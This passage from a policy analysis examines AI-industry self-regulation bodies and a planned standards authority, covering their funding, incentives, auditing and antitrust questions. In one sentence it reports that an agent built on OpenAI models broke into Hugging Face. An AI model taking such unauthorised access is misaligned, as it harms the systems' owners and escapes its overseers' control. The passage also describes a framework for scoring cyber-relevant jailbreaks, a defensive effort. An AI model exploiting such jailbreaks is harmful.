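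Some of the sharing has an obvious commercial purpose. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper imitation on a model's answers. One unnamed source said US officials had estimated that this cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Distillation can also be a safety problem, since the imitation may lack the original's safeguards, but a company can report an attack on its sales more easily than it can tell rivals that its own model is dangerous.

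The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers that aren't members. Sharing makes sense if an accident at one of those companies would hurt members too, although it gives nonmembers one less reason to pay dues.

The agreement doesn't replace reports to the government. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls information sharing and incident reporting complementary tools with different purposes, and warns that confusing them could produce schemes that do neither well. INPO does some of both, since it also alerts the nuclear regulator to serious problems.

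### Has the Forum's advice changed what developers do?

The Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, according to its *Publications* page. Several concern frontier AI frameworks, which are company policies on which dangerous capabilities would call for extra safeguards. In its annual report, the Forum claims "a key role in pioneering" these frameworks.

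The dates suggest that the Forum played a smaller role. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, a month before the Forum announced its first director. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon and Meta published theirs around the time of the Paris summit, and xAI, which wasn't a Forum member, published a draft. The Forum issued its first brief on the subject in November 2024 and began publishing detailed reports in April 2025. Its advice may have improved the frameworks, but the promise to governments better explains why members and a non-member published at about the same time.

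In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to find and use. A shared scale lets companies compare their findings and deal with the worst jailbreaks first. The scale is also partly self-enforcing, because a score is of little use to companies that don't use the same scale.

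But the announcement doesn't set a deadline for fixing a jailbreak with a high score. The Forum is also still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Executives from every member except Meta, five in all, praised the system in the announcement. Meta's absence doesn't show that it has left the Forum or objects to the scale.

### How far did the AI Safety Fund's money go?

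In October 2023 the Forum's founders and philanthropic donors promised more than $10 million for independent research, as The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole* reported. The Forum now puts the AI Safety Fund at $12 million. The philanthropic donors were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum hasn't published how much each donor gave, so it is unclear whether the companies gave most of the $12 million. Amazon and Meta are not listed as donors.

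The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant paid for a 322-question test on practical problems in virus experiments. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test to check whether an AI model gives dangerous help. Developers that gave nothing to the fund can also benefit from it.

The AI Safety Fund received more than 100 proposals for its second round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. After both rounds, it had at most about $2.8 million left, before subtracting any running costs. The Forum intends to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects and has not announced new contributions.

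The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over. Grantees who test AI models now depend on the Forum, whose directors work for companies that make those models. As far as anyone knows, the companies didn't seek this change, but they could have hired another independent administrator.

Hindustan Times reports that American AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure. Even if the total were only $200 billion, the whole fund, including the foundations' money, would equal less than one dollar for every $16,000 of that spending. The comparison leaves out the companies' own safety research, so it shows only how little they have pooled.

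AI companies have contributed more to at least one fund convened by a government. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The project now has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, which is more than half the size of the AI Safety Fund. Government sponsorship may have made OpenAI more confident that others would contribute, or OpenAI may have had more money to give than in 2023.

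### What did the Partnership on AI change?

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. They planned a board with equal numbers of company and non-company directors, and the partnership has since grown to more than 100 partners, including universities, campaign groups and news organisations. It is therefore less clearly a self-regulatory body than the Frontier Model Forum.

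Companies first funded the Partnership, and foundations have also supported it. American charities don't have to reveal their donors' names in public tax filings, and no full public record shows what each company has given. That makes it hard to judge whether the Partnership could survive without its largest corporate funders.

Baidu, the only large Chinese company in the Partnership, left in 2020 after less than two years, reportedly because of the cost of membership, although relations between the United States and China were also getting worse. Access Now, a digital rights group, left that October, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult campaigners regularly.

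Access Now was not neutral, since it had wanted the Partnership to take firmer positions on issues such as facial recognition. But it had seen the Partnership from the inside, and little public evidence contradicts its account. Some of the Partnership's early advice required no change from its largest members. In 2019, for example, it warned American courts against relying on risk-scoring software to decide whom to jail before trial, and few members had much to lose if courts took that advice.

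The Partnership's 2023 guidance on AI-generated images, audio and video came closer to its members' own business. OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC were among the first to endorse it, and supporters agreed to provide case studies of how they applied it. Anyone can read these case studies, which is more than the chemical industry's code required at first. But the companies wrote their own case studies, and some were already labelling AI-generated content for other reasons, including government pressure.

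The Partnership also launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It draws heavily on news reports, so it doesn't rely on companies to report their own incidents. A separate non-profit later took it over. The database is useful to researchers and to companies that never joined the Partnership, but there is no good measure of how many accidents it has prevented.

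### Can MLCommons make safety tests pay?

Companies have a commercial reason to join MLCommons. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests introduced in 2018 that measure how quickly computers can train and run AI models. Chip makers compete for good results because customers use the results to choose hardware. Like the owner of a certification mark, MLCommons controls the MLPerf name and has rules about how companies can use the results in advertising.

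In December 2024 MLCommons extended this approach to safety with AILuminate, a test that sends a chatbot thousands of questions about 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to suicide, and grades it from poor to excellent. MLCommons keeps half of the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. The top grade requires fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand, and no system in the first published results earned it.

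A company that sells customer-service chatbots could use a good grade from MLCommons to win business. But the first version of the test used single questions and answers, so it couldn't show whether an AI agent would misbehave over a long task. It also mainly covered harms that a buyer might worry about in an ordinary chatbot. Like the green clubs, MLCommons can support safety work that customers will pay for, but it has much less to sell where a danger falls mainly on the public.

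MLCommons has not published how much of its income comes from safety testing, and chip makers who want speed tests may be paying for much of the safety work. If so, the safety work survives as a by-product of the speed tests, as Olson thought most lobbying survived as a by-product of a group's other activities. This funding could be stable, but the safety programme would then depend on continued interest in chip benchmarks.

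### What happened when the government invited everyone?

An outside body, NIST, convened the US AI Safety Institute Consortium from the beginning. NIST is the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The first members, announced in February 2024, included the Frontier Model Forum and all six of its current members, the Partnership on AI, and MLCommons. The list also included Apple, Nvidia, banks, universities, the New York Public Library and a seed company, but not xAI.

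More than 200 organisations joined the consortium, which would have been very difficult for a group of competing developers to arrange. Members offered expertise to working groups on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. They didn't agree to follow the resulting guidance, and the consortium had no power to enforce it. It was therefore easy to recruit many members, and their number is little evidence of what companies would have done if membership had required more of them.

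The consortium brought competitors together under a government sponsor, but its purpose changed with the government. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement without references to AI safety and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute behind the consortium the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models and works with developers, but there is no public assessment of whether the consortium changed any member's conduct.

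### Which bodies have lasted?

| Body | Membership and money | What it asks of developers | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Grew from four members to six, with revenue up from $2 million to $3 million | Safety policies on entry, then voluntary sharing | Lasting on weak demands |
| AI Safety Fund | Has granted over $9 million of $12 million, with no renewal announced | Nothing beyond a donation | Shrinking |
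| Partnership on AI | More than 100 partners, despite some departures | Voluntary guidance, with case studies for some signatories | Lasting on weak demands |
| MLCommons | Supported by companies that want its tests | Nothing compulsory, but a bad grade can embarrass a company | Lasting, with unknown effects on safety |
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium | Over 200 members at the start, under a government sponsor | Voluntary expertise | Lost its original purpose |

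These bodies have asked little of their members from the start, so their survival doesn't show that developers would stay in a body that could delay a profitable product. There is also no evidence that members have fewer serious incidents than similar companies that haven't joined. That comparison may never be possible, because there are so few frontier developers and most of the American ones belong to the Forum.

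### Cheap publicity or a useful start?

Sceptics think that bodies like the Frontier Model Forum give companies good publicity for very little money. If dues are $500,000, a member pays less than many technology companies spend on a few senior engineers, and it can tell governments that it works with its rivals on safety without giving up any control over its products. The Safety Fund is also weak evidence for the Forum's value, because a separate organisation ran it for most of its first two years and the donors could have set it up without the Forum.

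The Forum may still be useful despite its small budget. Members supply their own experts, whose time doesn't appear in its accounts, and a warning about a serious jailbreak could be worth far more than the money spent sending it. The lack of published results is a stronger reason for scepticism. The oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety, despite its limits, publishes combined figures from members' incident reports. The Forum could similarly publish the number of warnings, how many companies sent them and how quickly members fixed the problems, without revealing how any attack works.

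Defenders reply that getting competitors to share anything sensitive is an achievement. Companies that discuss unreleased products can coordinate prices or launch dates, or at least be accused of it in a lawsuit. The Forum spent about a fifth of its first-year budget on lawyers, and members' lawyers helped define what the 2025 agreement would cover. A new body with stricter rules could build on that work.

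This defence is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Cybersecurity companies have long shared details of attacks, and a 2015 law gave American companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Information about a model's dangerous capabilities is more sensitive, because it may reveal to rivals what a company is about to release. The Forum says members have shared every kind of information the agreement covers, but its examples are security flaws, jailbreaks and safety protocols. It gives no example of a company warning the others about a dangerous capability in its own model.

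Three of the Forum's six members now want a separate standards body, which The Information reported they hoped to launch by early 2027. They could have asked the Forum to do that work but didn't, which suggests they see it mainly as a place to exchange information.

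## Could the standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sustain itself?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford to run a standards body. It is less certain that they would let it delay their products, since a company that waits may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The companies first asked for government involvement and are going ahead on their own because they didn't get it.

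### Where did the plan come from?

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI efforts, called for a US-led AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that AI companies would fund the body, which would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. Hassabis gave up his executive role in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

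On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work.

Unnamed sources told The Information that the companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. A Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), says the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true. The White House then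 reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

This suggests the founders doubted that a purely voluntary body would be enough. They may also have wanted rules that would bind Meta, or legal protection for working together.

### What do we know about it?

The companies hoped to launch the authority, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI's September statement confirmed that they were working on a body, but none of the companies has confirmed claims that it has already launched. Most of the other details come from unnamed sources.

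| | What the sources described | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, guidance on keeping earlier safety promises, and certification of auditors | Whether the authority will test models itself |
| Membership | Three founders, with Meta and many open-model developers outside the first round of evaluations | Who can join, and on what terms |
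| Money | A body modelled on FINRA, which charges its members | The budget and each company's share |
| Powers | Standards for deciding which models need evaluation | What happens to a company that breaks the rules |

The working group has considered prominent people to lead the authority, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Nobody had yet approached some of the candidates. A respected leader could embarrass a founding company by resigning, much as INPO's president embarrassed Philadelphia Electric by writing to its board. But some of the leading experts, such as Christiano, already have ties to the companies they would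 judge.

Some members of the working group want the authority to add to the testing that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does, because they think CAISI lacks the resources to keep up. They have not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

### Would the founders keep paying?

An authority with as much income as INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, would cost each of its three founders just under $40 million a year. That is about 80 times what members of the Frontier Model Forum seem to pay, but very little for companies that spend billions on data centres. If a serious incident at one developer would cost each founder $4 billion, the dues would be worth paying as long as the authority cut the yearly chance of such an incident by at least one percentage point.

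The small number of founders also helps. Each would notice at once if another stopped paying, and an authority that couldn't examine one of the three would be much less useful to the other two. This makes paying dues closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. With the same stakes as in the earlier all-or-nothing example, a founder would need to be only about 71 percent confident that each of its two rivals would pay, compared with 84 percent when there were four rivals.

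The companies also have evidence that one developer's accident can hurt the others. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order any company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems, and defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. The sponsors had probably begun drafting it before the disclosure, so the breach may have affected only the timing. Still, the bill and Australia's response to a different OpenAI incident give Google and Anthropic good reason to care how OpenAI runs its tests.

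### Would they slow down for one another?

Paying dues is much cheaper than delaying a product. Suppose each founding company is about to release a new model, and testing it properly would take three months. Waiting costs a company 10 in postponed sales, plus 5 for every rival that releases in the meantime and takes some of its customers. Each untested release costs every developer an average of 6, because an accident would harm the industry's reputation. If all three companies wait, each avoids 18 in reputational losses.

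| Outside developers that don't wait | Cost of waiting to each founder | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | −2 |

The founders can sustain a delay if Meta is the only developer that carries on, but not if a second one does too. Open models might take fewer customers than assumed here, and the agreement could then last with more developers outside it. Still, leaving out Meta and the open-model developers makes it harder for the founders to agree to any serious delay.

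The founders would also be tempted to cheat. With one outsider, a founder that waits gains 3. If it releases early while the other two wait, it gains 22, because it avoids all the losses from waiting, takes 5 from each of them and still benefits from their caution. To prevent this, the authority would need a penalty above 19. Expulsion would be enough only if membership were worth more than 19.

The tasks that sources listed for the authority don't include the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis proposed. Leaving it out would make the authority easier to start and sustain. But even ordinary testing before release will sometimes produce a result that a company doesn't like, and the founders would then have to decide whether to treat the authority's standards as more than advice.

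### Who would pay the evaluators?

Amodei proposed in his essay that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than those who receive only a finished model, but they depend on the company's continued cooperation.

If each developer hires its own evaluators, the evaluators have the same conflict of interest as the societies that certify ships. An evaluator with three equally large clients loses a third of its income if it offends one and that client leaves. It can run easier tests or describe a worrying result as inconclusive, so it may not have to lie to keep the contract.

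The authority could instead collect the money from all its members, choose the evaluators, and pay them the same whatever they found. An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports this arrangement. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) compared factories that hired their own pollution auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money, and the repeat checks may be essential.

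If the founders ran a central fund, they could still cut the budget after a bad year. They could reduce this risk by committing the money for several years and giving control of it to people who don't work for them.

Charities already pay for some of this work. METR, for example, has relied on donations and has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have to fear losing a client's fees, but it still has to fear losing access. Charities also may not want to pay indefinitely for work that rich companies could fund themselves.

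### Does the White House accord provide reassurance?

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord left room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

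The companies agreed on a timetable at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA. By 31 December, each would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum standards for these controls and would "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

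Common deadlines reassure each company, because it can spend money on auditors knowing that its rivals have promised to do so at the same time. The accord also includes Meta, which is reportedly not part of the authority's first round. If every signatory meets the January deadline, a founder will have more reason to expect the others to keep a more demanding promise.

But the companies will see only that Meta has hired an auditor, not whether the auditor is competent or what it finds. CNA's account mentions no penalty for missing a deadline. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed even though they reportedly helped stop the executive order, which suggests they expected the accord to burden them much less than a regulator would.

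One of the authority's main tasks would be to certify auditors, but the signatories have to hire theirs by the end of December, when there may not yet be an authority or a shared standard for judging auditors. A company that later had to replace its auditor might resist, or press the authority to approve it.

The Dumfries House Principles offer less reassurance. King Charles launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, and executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others attended. Under the principles, developers and those who deploy their models share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National reports that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation.

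### Which laws would back private inspectors with force?

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the state license private organisations to certify AI systems. Certified developers would gain a defence against some injury lawsuits, which is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, supplied by the government. This could attract careless developers as well as careful ones, since companies that expect lawsuits gain most from protection. The scheme would therefore depend on certifiers being willing to reject companies.

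The three main federal proposals would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them.

| Bill | Who would check the models | What the government could do | What might be left for the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Writing detailed standards |
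| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before a model's release | Advising on tests, if the regulator wanted its help |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Set binding standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | Mostly sharing lessons between companies |

The FRONTIER Act, which would create a Commerce Department official to license the verifiers, comes closest to supporting a private system. A summary of the July text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million a day for each violation. At that rate, a company that broke one rule for three months would owe about $90 million, and it might pay that to release an important model early. The power to stop the company's work would matter more. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports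 that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk."

The duties in the July text depended on a developer's size. *Congress moves at tech pace* says that anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish information about it and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the official in charge could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, some could escape the law.

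Fathom, a non-profit that supports independent verification, likes the idea of competing verifiers whose licences the government can revoke. Competition might produce better tests, but it would also let developers look for a lenient verifier, as shipowners have done with classification societies. Revoking licences prevents this only if officials can recognise a bad verifier before an accident exposes it. An earlier draft would have partly guarded against this by having the government decide how much risk was acceptable and having verifiers report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the draft.

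The planned authority would probably not qualify as an independent verifier, because it would be checking the companies that founded it. But it could write tests for verifiers to use, as ASTM and similar bodies write standards that governments adopt. Its rules would then have legal force without its founders having to punish one another.

It is unclear whether Congress will pass any of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, and the FRONTIER Act's original Republican co-author has not signed on to the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, but most of its measures would take effect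 only 18 months after it became law, which would be mid-2028 even if it passed in January.

Outside auditing may be easier to pass than other parts of these bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo named it among the ideas that both large developers and safety advocates support. Other countries could also act first. Piper Alderman explains that Australia's proposed rules would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce the rules.

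The prospect of a law could strengthen the authority, but each company could still leave the work to the others unless the law would favor members.

### Do the companies need an antitrust waiver?

Amodei asked for a waiver from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was suspicious of the request, and OpenAI thought the companies didn't need one.

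Who is right depends on what the companies want to do. Certifying auditors and agreeing how to report incidents should carry only modest legal risk if the procedures are fair, so OpenAI's view is reasonable for the tasks that The Information's sources described. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, judging by the engineers' bidding case, so Amodei has a stronger argument for a waiver if he wants the industry to slow down together.

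The White House's request that the companies agree among themselves doesn't necessarily protect them from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval from government officials would not have protected oil companies that fixed prices.

The FTC chairman's suspicion is also reasonable. Three leading developers that discuss when to release their models could use a real safety concern to protect their profits, and outsiders would struggle to tell which motive mattered more. A waiver could reduce this danger by covering only delays that a government agency had approved for a fixed period, but that would require the kind of federal supervision the companies failed to get.

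Congress could start with a narrower bill, such as the bipartisan one described by Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026). It would let developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. This would help with jailbreaks and stolen models, and it wouldn't need to let companies jointly decide to stop selling a product.

### Whom would the authority protect?

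Supporters can reasonably argue that even a weak authority would be better than separate company policies. If the three developers used the same tests, their models would be easier to compare, and a common definition of a serious incident would make it harder to hide one. These benefits don't require Congress to act. The founders also employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, whom a new government agency might struggle to hire.

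Critics worry that the authority could become a barrier to new competitors. A $20 million test would equal 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 40 percent for one that brings in $50 million. Developers of open models also can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would prevent open release. Such a rule might be good for safety, but it would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors.

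The reported plan would initially place the burden mainly on its founders, because Meta and many open-model developers would be outside the first round of evaluations. The authority could extend its standards to them once their models became capable enough, but by then the founders would have written rules that these competitors had little chance to influence. Giving the competitors votes early on would partly answer objections to this, though it might also make the rules weaker.

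The founders' lobbying gives critics another reason for caution. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one journalist's reading of a discussion draft, but it matters because Anthropic is the founder that has most often presented itself as willing to accept costly rules. If its proposals reflect its commercial interests, those of an authority run by three developers probably will too.

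Zuckerberg thinks each company's own incentives are enough. He has a point about everyday failures, because customers can leave a company whose chatbot gives bad advice, and in Tsoy's model competition can push companies to spend more on this kind of safety. But in the example of the delayed models, an untested release causes a loss of 6 for each of four developers, or 24 in total. A company deciding alone would count only its own loss of 6 and ignore any harm to people outside the industry.
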